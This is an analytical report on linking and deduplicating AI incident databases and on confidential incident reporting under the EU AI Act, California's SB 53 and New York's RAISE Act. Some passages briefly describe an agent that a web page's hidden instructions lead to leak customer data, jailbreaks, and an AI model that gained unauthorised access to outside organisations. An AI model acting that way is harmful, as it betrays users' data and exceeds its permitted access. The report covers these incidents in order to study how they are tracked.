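| Field | m | u | m ÷ u |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Month | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Country | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |
| System identifier | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 |

If two records agree on the developer, month and country, the odds of a match increase by a factor of 19 × 45 × 3 = 2,565. The odds are then 2,565 to 5,499, a probability of about 0.32, so the pair is still more likely to be a coincidence than a match.

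Replacing the developer with a system identifier gives a factor of 900 × 45 × 3 = 121,500, and the probability rises to about 0.96. Counting the pairs that agree on all three fields shows why:

| Fields that agree | True matches | Coincidences | Share that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer, month and country | 462 | 990 | 32% |
| System, month and country | 437 | 20 | 96% |

Matching on the system identifier removes nearly all the coincidental matches. In this example, it also finds slightly fewer of the 600 shared events, because the identifier's m is lower than the developer's. More than a quarter of the true matches disagree on at least one of the three fields.

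A disagreement multiplies the odds of a match by (1 − m) ÷ (1 − u), which is about 0.1 for the month. If two records have the same system and country but different months, the probability that they match is about 5%. The months would often differ for AIM's late entries on old incidents. Comparing the date of the harm instead of the date of the article would help, if both databases record it.

In Fellegi and Sunter's method, software links pairs of records that score above an upper cut-off, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest for a person to check. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* describes manual review as the usual recourse when automated methods are inconclusive. Where to set the cut-offs depends on whether it is worse to merge two separate incidents or to miss a duplicate. A researcher counting deaths might want to check every doubtful pair, while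 somebody building a search page could tolerate a few duplicates.

Analysts don't know m, u or the number of shared events at the start, so they estimate them from pairs that people have already checked or from patterns in the data. AI incident databases would need to build a set of checked pairs.

### When the fields are not independent

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the fields are independent both among true matches and among pairs that don't match. Within each group, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely.

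This assumption is easy to violate. If an analyst uses both the system identifier and the developer, the calculation multiplies the odds by another 19 and raises the probability from 96% to 99.8%. But two records with the same system almost always have the same developer, so the developer adds hardly any evidence and the true probability is still about 96%.

Waves of similar incidents cause a more serious problem. If a new image generator lets people make sexualised deepfakes, many separate incidents will involve the same system in the same month. Suppose unrelated records about the same system have a 20% chance of listing the same month, instead of the 2% in the table. The number of coincidences rises from 20 to 198, and the share of matches that are true falls from 96% to 69%. Details such as the victim's town or the court's case number would then be more useful than the month.

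Empty fields can also cause software to misidentify duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres treated a field as matching if it was blank in both reports. Their method otherwise required nearly all the details to agree, allowing at most one missing item or one different character in certain fields. They acknowledge that the method can discard genuine reports and miss duplicates.

Counting two blank fields as a match would be risky for AI incidents. Two valid records in ETSI's format could both omit the system, developer, date and country, and software would then count four matches without any evidence that the records describe the same incident. Ignoring a field when either record leaves it blank is safer.

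### Matching new reports to AIID incidents

Comparing whole texts can help when fields are incomplete. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this for deciding whether a new report belongs to an existing incident, a task AIID's editors do by hand.

The AIID data was from October 2024 and contained 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, excluding the entries that AIID classifies as issues. One incident shows why exact matching is unreliable. A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to AIID's description, 24 workers went to hospital, while according to one report's headline, 54 received treatment. Both figures can be correct, but a program comparing the numbers might conclude that these were different accidents.

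The researchers' preferred method uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they use different words. The software compares a new report's embedding with that of every incident and ranks the incidents by similarity. The researchers trained the models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on 475 reports:

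| Method | Correct incident in the top 3 | Correct incident in the top 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared words (BM25) | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Shared words plus generated search queries | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Best model that reads both texts together | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Best embedding model | 98.2% | 99.0% |

The best model was small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Judging by another of its scores, it put the correct incident first about 95% of the time. Its top-3 score fell to 77.2% when it used only titles, so database maintainers who want to link their records should share descriptions as well as titles.

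Russo and colleagues also added training data in date order, in five stages from 571 to 2,855 reports. The results were uneven, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The top-3 score rose from 92.1% to 95.3% overall but dipped to 88.3% at the third stage. The top-10 score was 97.5% at both the start and the end.

These results show that the software is very good at helping an editor find an existing incident, but they don't show how well it would recognise a new one. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, and the software always produces a ranked list, even when none of the incidents matches. With 815 incidents among 3,805 reports, roughly one report in five must have been the first about its incident. To handle those reports, the software would need a cut-off below which it reports no match, and the study gives no error rate for that decision.

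Linking AIID to AIM may also be harder than linking reports within AIID. AIID's editors write an incident's description after reading reports about it, possibly including some of the test reports. They don't base that description on the AIM entry, whose sources may be in another language.

Even so, embeddings would be a good first step. In the invented example, software could use them to pick the ten most similar records in the larger database for each of the 1,500 records in the smaller one. That leaves 15,000 pairs instead of 3.3 million. A current language model could then compare the texts in each pair to determine whether they describe the same event, and a person could check the doubtful pairs.

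### How vigiMatch finds duplicate drug reports

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used automated record linkage on VigiBase for over a decade. Its software, vigiMatch, originally applied Fellegi and Sunter's method. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* presents a new version that combines similar scores with a machine-learning model trained on known duplicates and non-duplicates.

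The software first reduces the number of pairs to compare, a step called *blocking*. It compares two reports only if they share at least one active ingredient and at least one of MedDRA's broad classes of reaction. In a random sample of 100 million pairs, this left about 2.4 million for the drug model and 6.2 million for the vaccine model.

It then scores how well two reports match on the patient's age and sex, the dates, the drugs and the reactions. A match on a rare value counts more than a match on a common one, because two reports that mention dronedarone, a heart drug, are more likely to be duplicates than two that mention paracetamol. Likewise, two AI incident reports about an obscure tutoring app are more likely to describe the same event than two about ChatGPT.

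A shared vocabulary helps record linkage most during blocking. AI incident databases could compare only records with the same developer and the same broad type of harm. The categories would have to be broad, because software never examines a pair that blocking has removed. If one database put a data leak under "privacy" and the other under "human rights", a rule requiring identical categories would miss the match.

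vigiMatch also has a safeguard against relying on categories too much. If the patient details and dates count against a match overall, it rejects the pair, however well the drugs and reactions agree. An AI incident database could likewise refuse to merge records that agree on the system and type of harm but have conflicting victims and dates.

The Uppsala researchers measured *precision*, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, and *recall*, the share of known duplicates that the software finds:

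| Method | Precision | Recall in different test sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| Previous version | 41% | 24–53% |

The new version is clearly better, but nearly half the pairs of drug reports it flags are separate cases. Deleting one report from every flagged pair would remove thousands of genuine reports from a database as large as VigiBase. AI incident databases will probably need human checks too, especially since they have fewer standard fields.

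Some of the previous version's mistakes would be easy to repeat. It treated two reports from the same country as more likely to be duplicates if that country had few reports, which may have caused many of the false matches in some countries. The new version no longer does this. Vaccination campaigns also made separate cases hard to tell apart, because many people of similar age receive the same vaccine at about the same time and report similar reactions.

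AIID has a cluster of records describing many similar events in Kosovo, a rarely named country. Software that treated a shared country and month as strong evidence of duplication could merge a dozen separate incidents into a few.

### A total that includes duplicates

Researchers sometimes combine incident databases without linking the records. Popchanovska and colleagues did this to study how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They collected 9,705 entries: 1,200 from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM. They represented each entry with one news article, so a heavily reported incident counted only once within a database unless that database had listed it twice.

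The paper clearly states that the merge did not remove duplicates between databases. One incident in its case studies appears in all three databases. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. That incident accounts for three of the 9,705 entries.

Nobody knows how many separate events the entries describe. If no database repeated its own events, the total would range from 7,027, if AIM included every event in the other two, to 9,705, if the three databases shared no events. The total could be below 7,027 because AIM tends to split single events into several entries.

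The duplicates have little effect on the study's main results, which are percentages for each database. Response types that the researchers added to an existing taxonomy made up 36.9% of labels in AIID, 37.1% in AIAAIC and 41.9% in AIM. These figures don't change when an incident also appears in another database. Totals across the three databases are less reliable. For example, some of the 288 labels for denial or avoidance may refer to the same company's response to the same incident.

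Linking the records would also have provided more information about each event. For Air Canada, the AIAAIC entry gives the compensation as about C$812, the AIID entry reports that the airline would comply, and the AIM entry reports that it had not granted a refund. The last two seem to conflict unless they are read in chronological order. A merged record should therefore keep every statement, with its source and date.

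### Estimating how many events both databases missed

Once the records are linked, analysts can use the overlap to estimate how many events are in neither database. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

In the invented example, the smaller database has 600 of the larger one's 2,200 events, or about 27%. If it also found 27% of all events, its 1,500 records are 27% of the total:

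1,500 × 2,200 ÷ 600 = 5,500

The merged database has 1,500 + 2,200 − 600 = 3,100 events, so the estimate implies that both databases missed another 2,400.

The estimate is very sensitive to linkage errors. If the software misses half the matches, the apparent overlap is 300 and the estimate doubles to 11,000. The merged database would grow only from 3,100 to 3,400, so the error might not be obvious from the total. Linking only the pairs that agree on system, month and country would give 457 links, 20 of them wrong, and an estimate of about 7,200.

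| Links found | Events in the merged database | Estimated total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 (all correct) | 3,100 | 5,500 |
| 457 (exact agreement on three fields) | 3,243 | About 7,200 |
| 300 (half the matches missed) | 3,400 | 11,000 |

An analyst can test the links by having people check a random sample of accepted pairs and a sample of rejected pairs that came close to the cut-off. The second sample matters because it can reveal missed matches, which inflate the estimate.

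### Why shared news sources break the method

Capture-recapture assumes that finding an event in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. But Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and AIM probably draw on many of the same sources. Both databases are likely to pick up a story in a major newspaper and may miss one in a small local paper.

Suppose there were really 10,000 events, of which 1,000 received wide press coverage:

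| Events | Actual number | In the smaller database | In the larger database | In both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Widely covered | 1,000 | 600 | 760 | 456 |
| Barely covered | 9,000 | 900 | 1,440 | 144 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **1,500** | **2,200** | **600** |

The totals for the two databases and their overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 5,500, little more than half the true number. Widely covered events make up three-quarters of the overlap, which makes the databases seem to have found a larger share of all events than they have.

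Applying the formula to each row separately would give the correct totals of 1,000 and 9,000. This works only if press coverage can be measured well and the two databases are independent within each group. It can't account for events that received no coverage, since they had no chance of entering either database.

An extreme case is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which takes all its records from AIID. The overlap would be the whole tracker, so the formula would estimate the total number of AI incidents in the world as the size of AIID.

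Other differences push the estimate upwards. Two databases may share few events because one relies mainly on English-language news while the other covers many languages, or because only one accepts near misses. Under the formula, a small overlap implies that many events are missing. These errors can partly cancel the effect of shared news sources, but two lists alone aren't enough to work out by how much, so the estimate can't be used even as a safe minimum.

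A third list from a source other than the news, such as court files, would help analysts test whether the databases are independent. For now, the number of distinct events in the merged database is easier to defend than an estimate of the total number of events.

### Media attention, language and missing usage figures

Even perfect linkage cannot account for events that never reach the databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through to be included. People have to detect the harm, attribute it to AI and record it. The record has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

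Differences between countries compound with each filter. If each of six filters lets through 80% of events in one country and 50% in another, about 26% of the first country's events will reach the database, compared with less than 2% of the second's. The first country will appear to have nearly 17 times as many incidents, even if the true numbers are equal.

Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is most likely to pass all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Individual applicants may not realise what happened or be able to afford a legal case, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

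Language can also affect the quality of the records that get in. Popchanovska and colleagues checked a sample of the responses their language model extracted from articles and found that 86.7% were faithful to the source. The errors were concentrated in non-English articles. A comparison between countries could therefore be wrong because of missing events, badly processed ones or both.

Trends are somewhat safer than comparisons between countries, because a bias that stays the same from year to year partly cancels out. But media interest in AI changes quickly, and so does the number of people using it. The estimates that Mengesha and colleagues made for chatbots and self-harm in the United States show how far apart the possible measures can be:

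| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in AIM | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated share of responses that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

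According to the estimates, total harm rose, but each conversation became safer as companies improved their models. A reader who saw only the first two rows would instead conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. Removing duplicates from AIM reduces its increase from nearly tenfold to threefold, though three cases are far too few to establish a trend.

The estimates are rough too, partly because the researchers filled in missing months by assuming steady growth. When they allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation had not, and a 10% probability that the risk had grown. The remaining 32% or so was too uncertain to classify.

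For most kinds of harm, even this much is impossible because companies don't publish usage figures. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams because nobody knows how many attempts fail. For fraud with cloned voices, they had to use a broad measure of who might be exposed instead of the number of people criminals had targeted.

Comparing incident counts between countries requires usage figures for each country. If one country has 300 incidents and another has 100, the first may have a worse safety record, three times as many users, or more journalists covering AI. Better categories or links won't show which explanation is right, but database maintainers can make the counts easier to interpret by publishing the number of sources they monitor in each country and language, and by noting when that number changes.

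## Including confidential reports

Newspapers can't cover incidents that only a developer knows about. Companies' reports to regulators could fill part of that gap. They could also serve as the second list, from outside the news, that researchers need to estimate how many events have been missed. But the laws that require these reports also keep most of them secret, so merging them with public records depends on who may read them and what those readers may share.

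### Who may read a report

The table compares the three main laws. CounselStack, a legal research site, reproduces the reporting section of California's SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* has the equivalent section of the RAISE Act. The EU's confidentiality rules are in *Article 78* of the AI Act.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
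| Who receives the reports? | National authorities; the AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models | The Office of Emergency Services | The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust |
| Who else may see them? | Other authorities that apply the Act | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
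| Can they go abroad? | Yes, to regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state | The law doesn't mention foreign governments | The law neither mentions nor excludes foreign governments |
| What must the authority release? | Article 73 requires no publication | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | An anonymised annual summary, from 2028 |

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident must immediately notify the European Commission. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The Commission should therefore hear about every reported incident with a high-risk system. This would be a good start for an EU database, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to build one.

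*Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A regulator that deleted a closed case could compare it with a similar failure five years later only if it had kept a short description. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article is lopsided in practice, although its text looks balanced, and proposes giving regulators confidential, enforceable access.

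California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but they differ in how freely officials may share them. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report on, whereas New York's may share reports at their discretion. It is also unclear whether California's "appropriate state agencies" include those of other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York might then be able to share reports with California more easily than California could with New York.

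For now, the public learns about these reports mainly from journalists. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI did file, about something the AI Act may not have covered. California said that the July attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although Herbosch considers the same attack reportable in the EU.

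Without such articles, an outsider couldn't tell whether a regulator had no report because nothing happened, because the law didn't apply, or because the company didn't report an incident.

### California's annual summary

California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state's register of official reports has an entry for the summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, which lists the legislature as the recipient and has a space for a link to each year's edition. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the summary to the governor.

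The summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed since the previous summary. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't specify any categories, a minimum count or a machine-readable format, so the office could meet the requirement with a few paragraphs of prose.

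Several of these rules will affect the totals:

- **The summary covers incidents by when the office reviewed them.** An incident from December 2026 could first appear in the summary for January 2028.
- **The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.** A busy year could produce a lower total simply because staff read fewer public reports.
- **Developers may eventually report under a federal rule instead.** If California designates such a rule as equivalent, companies that follow it need not send their reports to the state. New York would still require a copy.
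- **The threshold may change.** Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends expanding incident reporting, which would add events that don't qualify today.

Both states require their reporting forms to include the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. These items seem like a good start on a common schema, but neither law requires a model name, a harm category or a case number, so the states could still be unable to sort or match their reports.

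The same incident may also appear in both states' summaries. Anonymised totals wouldn't reveal the overlap, but the two offices could find it by comparing their files.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, warns that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page gives the public and developers a portal for confidential reports. New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, but neither the law nor the announcement lists the companies that have registered, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

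### Voluntary exchanges

Companies also share some information that the law doesn't require them to share. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three kinds of information it handles: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

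None of these has to involve an incident. For example, one developer might warn the others about a jailbreak before anyone has used it to do harm. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and in its slides it advises against setting up exchanges that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. Sharing this information can help members fix weaknesses quickly, but it would add little to a count of harm.

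MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Organisations submit incidents, mainly attacks on AI systems, and trusted contributors receive anonymised versions. The scheme is closer to an incident database than the forum's exchange is, but the public can't search the protected records or compare them with AIID's.

Governments also have plans for exchanges. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Little is public about the channel's format, including what would count as an incident and whether either side would keep records. Urgent warnings might require only named contacts and a secure line, but comparing incidents over time would also require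 agreed definitions and fields.

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. One request concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

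### Why companies hold back

Lawsuits are probably the most important reason. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that anyone suing a company for damages has to prove harm, and that an incident report is a written record of harm. A frank account of the cause helps both engineers and the plaintiff's lawyers, who may be able to obtain it through discovery. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar cases waiting. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that documenting harm had become riskier.

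Trade secrets, security and privacy are also reasons to keep reports confidential. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Suppose an AI agent visits a web page with hidden instructions and sends a customer's data to a stranger. To find the cause, investigators would want the page, the agent's written reasoning, the developer's instructions to the agent and a log of its actions. Those records could also contain the customer's browsing history, part of the product's design and a working method for repeating the attack.

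Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some of the evidence in the incident report and having developers and deployers keep the rest, to give to investigators on request. This lets a regulator start with a short report without losing the logs. It would also suit a merged database, which needs to record that the logs exist and who has them but rarely needs a copy.

### The missing federation

McGregor writes that AIID's founders named the organisation behind it the Responsible AI Collaborative because they expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years after he began the work, that collaboration has not developed as they had hoped.

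His main explanation for companies is that they fear lawsuits. Many do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incidents into engineering requirements. That might make products safer, but outsiders wouldn't see the incidents that led to the changes.

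His explanation for governments is political. Officials have decades of experience sharing data on software vulnerabilities, which most people think benefits both companies and the public. But data on harm can increase the liability of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and distribute data on dangerous products, and people still contest that authority.

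McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later, once they have the staff and systems. He also asks them to label the result "AI security-incident data", so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm. A persistent identifier for the definition of an AI security incident would keep that limit clear in any merged database, even to software that doesn't process the title.

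Lee Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, argue for a broader start, with one national framework in the United States for mandatory, voluntary and public reports. It would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt. They argue that separate schemes for each state or industry would produce data too inconsistent for statistics, and that a common framework is easier to introduce before AI spreads further. They also want an independent board to investigate the causes of major incidents, like the one transport already has.

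If governments collected confidential reports only on security incidents, they would miss a hospital system that recommends ten times the correct dose, and most cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. A merged database would then have detailed official records of attacks but only news reports of other harms, and users could easily conclude that attacks were the larger problem.

NIST has chosen a middle course. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and one on harm from misuse or malfunction. The second focuses on national security and public safety, so it might still exclude a discriminatory recruitment tool.

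McGregor argues about what governments can achieve politically, and Lee Dixon and Frase argue about what the data need to contain. A government could satisfy much of both arguments by starting with security incidents and recording them in a format that already has codes for every kind of harm. Adding other incidents later would then require new reporting rules but not a new schema.

### What hospitals and airlines did

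Aviation has a well-known way of getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no national system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

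NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, funds the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, subject to some conditions. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA's analysts include experienced pilots and air traffic controllers. They group reports about the same event and may phone the person who filed a report to clarify details. They remove the names and return the identifying part of the form only after these steps. A typical public record gives the month but not the day, and calls the airline an "air carrier".

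The system has received more than two million reports and sends warnings about hazards. NASA cautions that its database can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. The protection would also address only part of an AI company's worries, because a regulator can waive its own penalties but can't stop an injured customer from suing.

Under a 2005 US federal law, hospitals can voluntarily send information about errors to specialised patient safety organisations. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain that information or use it in court, but they can still get the original medical records as evidence.

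In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that this legal privilege didn't cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to make. If Congress created a similar privilege for AI companies, it would have to decide whether reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act qualified. It would also have to weigh better safety data against the interests of people seeking compensation.

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) supplies the system's shared vocabulary, the Common Formats, which define the fields and terms for reporting harm, near misses and unsafe conditions. A separate centre removes identifying details before the reports enter a national database.

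AHRQ published the first data from that database in 2019, 14 years after the law passed. An inspector general's report that year found that over half of US general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those found it valuable. But participation is voluntary, and many hospitals already had their own reporting software and categories, so even good formats and strong legal protection did not produce complete national data. Lee Dixon and Frase conclude that voluntary reporting in US health care has left incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts can't compare.

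### How a count of one identifies a company

Removing companies' names from a table doesn't necessarily hide them. Suppose a regulator receives 14 reports in two months and replaces the names of the three developers with letters:

| Developer | January: data breach | January: injury | February: data breach | February: injury | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
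| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **6** | **3** | **4** | **1** | **14** |

A local newspaper has reported that a warehouse robot running an AI model from an imaginary company, Northlake, injured a worker in February. The table has only one injury in February, so a reader who knows that the regulator received a report about it can work out that A is Northlake. The reader then learns that Northlake reported five data breaches, none of which had been public.

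Hiding only the single injury wouldn't help, because anyone could recover it by subtracting A's other figures from its total of 6. The regulator would have to hide more cells or drop the totals. Even a count of two can be revealing, because if two companies reported one injury each, each can work out that the other had one.

Statistical agencies often refuse to publish small counts. For instance, the US agency that runs Medicare suppresses patient counts from 1 to 10. That rule would leave only the zeros and the overall total of 14 in this table.

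Leaving out the developers and combining the months is more useful. The table then shows ten data breaches and four injuries, and no longer links Northlake's injury to its other reports. But it also can't show which developers had repeated failures or whether breaches were becoming more common. VigiBase can publish much more detailed tables because it has tens of millions of reports from many thousands of hospitals, companies and patients. The frontier AI laws cover only a small number of developers, so it is unusually easy to identify which developer a report came from.

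### What removing names does to duplicates

The details that identify a company are also the ones that help software find duplicates. This is how a regulator might anonymise one of Northlake's data breaches:

| Detail | Original report | Anonymised record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlake | Large developer |
| System | Northlake Agent 4.2 | AI agent |
| Date | 14 February | First quarter |
| Place | A clinic in Sacramento | United States |
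| Type of harm | Data breach | Data breach |
| Description | Full account | One general sentence |

If AI agents were involved in all ten data breaches in the earlier table, all ten could end up with the same values. An analyst couldn't tell which of the 45 possible pairs, if any, were duplicates. The system identifier, by far the strongest evidence in the record-linkage example, is gone. The harm category remains, but it is the least useful detail for telling one data breach from another.

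Replacing names with codes can restore some links. California and New York could agree on a secret key and a formula that combines the key with a company's name to produce a code. The same name always gives the same code, and nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the name. The two states could then compare codes without exchanging names.

The key has to stay secret. If there were no key, or if it leaked, anybody could put the names of a few dozen AI developers through the formula and see which codes came out.

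The inputs also have to be identical. "Northlake" and "Northlake Inc." would produce unrelated codes, so the states should use a persistent identifier for the company, such as its legal entity identifier. Ideally, the developer would also put the same case number on both reports, as E2B's worldwide case number allows for drug reports. The states could then turn that number into a code and find the duplicate immediately.

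Codes are harder to match than the original details. The codes for 14 and 15 February look no more alike than those for two dates years apart, so software can't spot a near match, and a person can't check a doubtful pair by reading the descriptions. AIID's editors couldn't link their public record of the breach to a confidential report unless somebody with the key coded that record for them. And if every Northlake report has the same company code, publishing that code brings back the problem with developer A.

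It is therefore much better to link reports before anonymising them, as NASA does. That requires someone who is allowed to see the original reports from every authority.

### Four ways to share

The main designs differ in what leaves the regulator's office:

| Design | Joint search | Pooled counts | Record-level merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public metadata with restricted records | Yes, but only of basic details | Yes, by the published categories | Only by people with access to the full records |
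| Aggregate tables | No | Yes, but possibly with duplicates | No |
| Queries run inside each authority | Partly: users learn who has matching records | Yes, but with duplicates unless authorities compare codes | No |
| De-identified records held by a trusted body | Yes | Yes, without known duplicates if the body links reports first | Only inside the body, before it removes identifying details |

With *public metadata*, a regulator would publish a short entry for each report and keep the report restricted. The entry could list an identifier, the quarter, a broad type of harm, the legal definition the event met, and instructions for requesting access. A researcher studying data breaches would at least know that ten relevant reports existed and whom to ask. The entries would have to be vague enough to protect companies like Northlake. Neither state law clearly provides for such a list, since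 both call for aggregated information in the annual summaries.

*Aggregate tables* are the easiest to introduce because California and New York already have to produce summaries. If both states used the same harm categories and time periods, readers could compare the tables row by row, but adding the rows together would still count some incidents twice.

*Queries run inside each authority* let the reports stay where they are. A researcher sends a precisely defined query, and each regulator runs it on its own files and returns only the counts. The FDA's Sentinel system studies drug safety in a similar way, with insurers and health systems keeping their own patient data. This design suits questions that nobody anticipated when choosing the categories for a table.

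But two questions that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when somebody compares the answers. If a user asks for the number of incidents in the Northlake example, the answer is 14. If the user then excludes developers based in Texas, where Northlake is the only one, the answer is 8, so the user can work out that Northlake has six reports. Regulators would have to limit such combinations, refuse queries whose answers differ by only a few reports, or add a little random error to each answer.

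A *trusted body* could do the most. It would receive full reports, link those about the same event, and release versions without identifying details. Before removing those details, it could also match the reports to AIID and AIM to find out how many of the incidents had never appeared in the news. Publishing a link to an AIID record would reveal the company, however, so the body might have to publish only the number of matches.

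This design also faces the greatest legal obstacles. *Article 78* allows the EU to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, and California and New York may pass reports to certain parts of government. None of these provisions clearly lets a private nonprofit such as the Responsible AI Collaborative receive confidential reports. A government agency would fit more easily into the current rules, though companies might be reluctant to confide in one that could also punish them.

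California and New York could combine these designs by first agreeing on the rows of their annual tables, then privately comparing coded case numbers to remove duplicates from the total. Neither step would require a central database, though California might need clearer authority to share case numbers with another state.

### Vocabulary, law and trust

A shared vocabulary would make some of these obstacles much easier to overcome. Regulators could use the same harm categories in their tables, send the same question to several authorities and produce matching codes from the same company identifier. They could also use codes for missing values, as E2B does, with "trade secret" or "security" marking facts that a regulator had withheld.

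Only lawmakers can decide who may receive a report, how long an authority may keep it and whether a plaintiff can use it in court. They could also require identifiers in the same laws. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act required a case number that stayed the same in every jurisdiction, California and New York could count an incident reported to both states only once, without revealing anything new to the public.

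Trust is harder to legislate, but reports of near misses depend on it because a company can often keep quiet about them. Pilots trust NASA with reports of their own errors because it has protected reporters for 50 years. An AI reporting body would need time to earn the same trust, and could lose it with a single leak.
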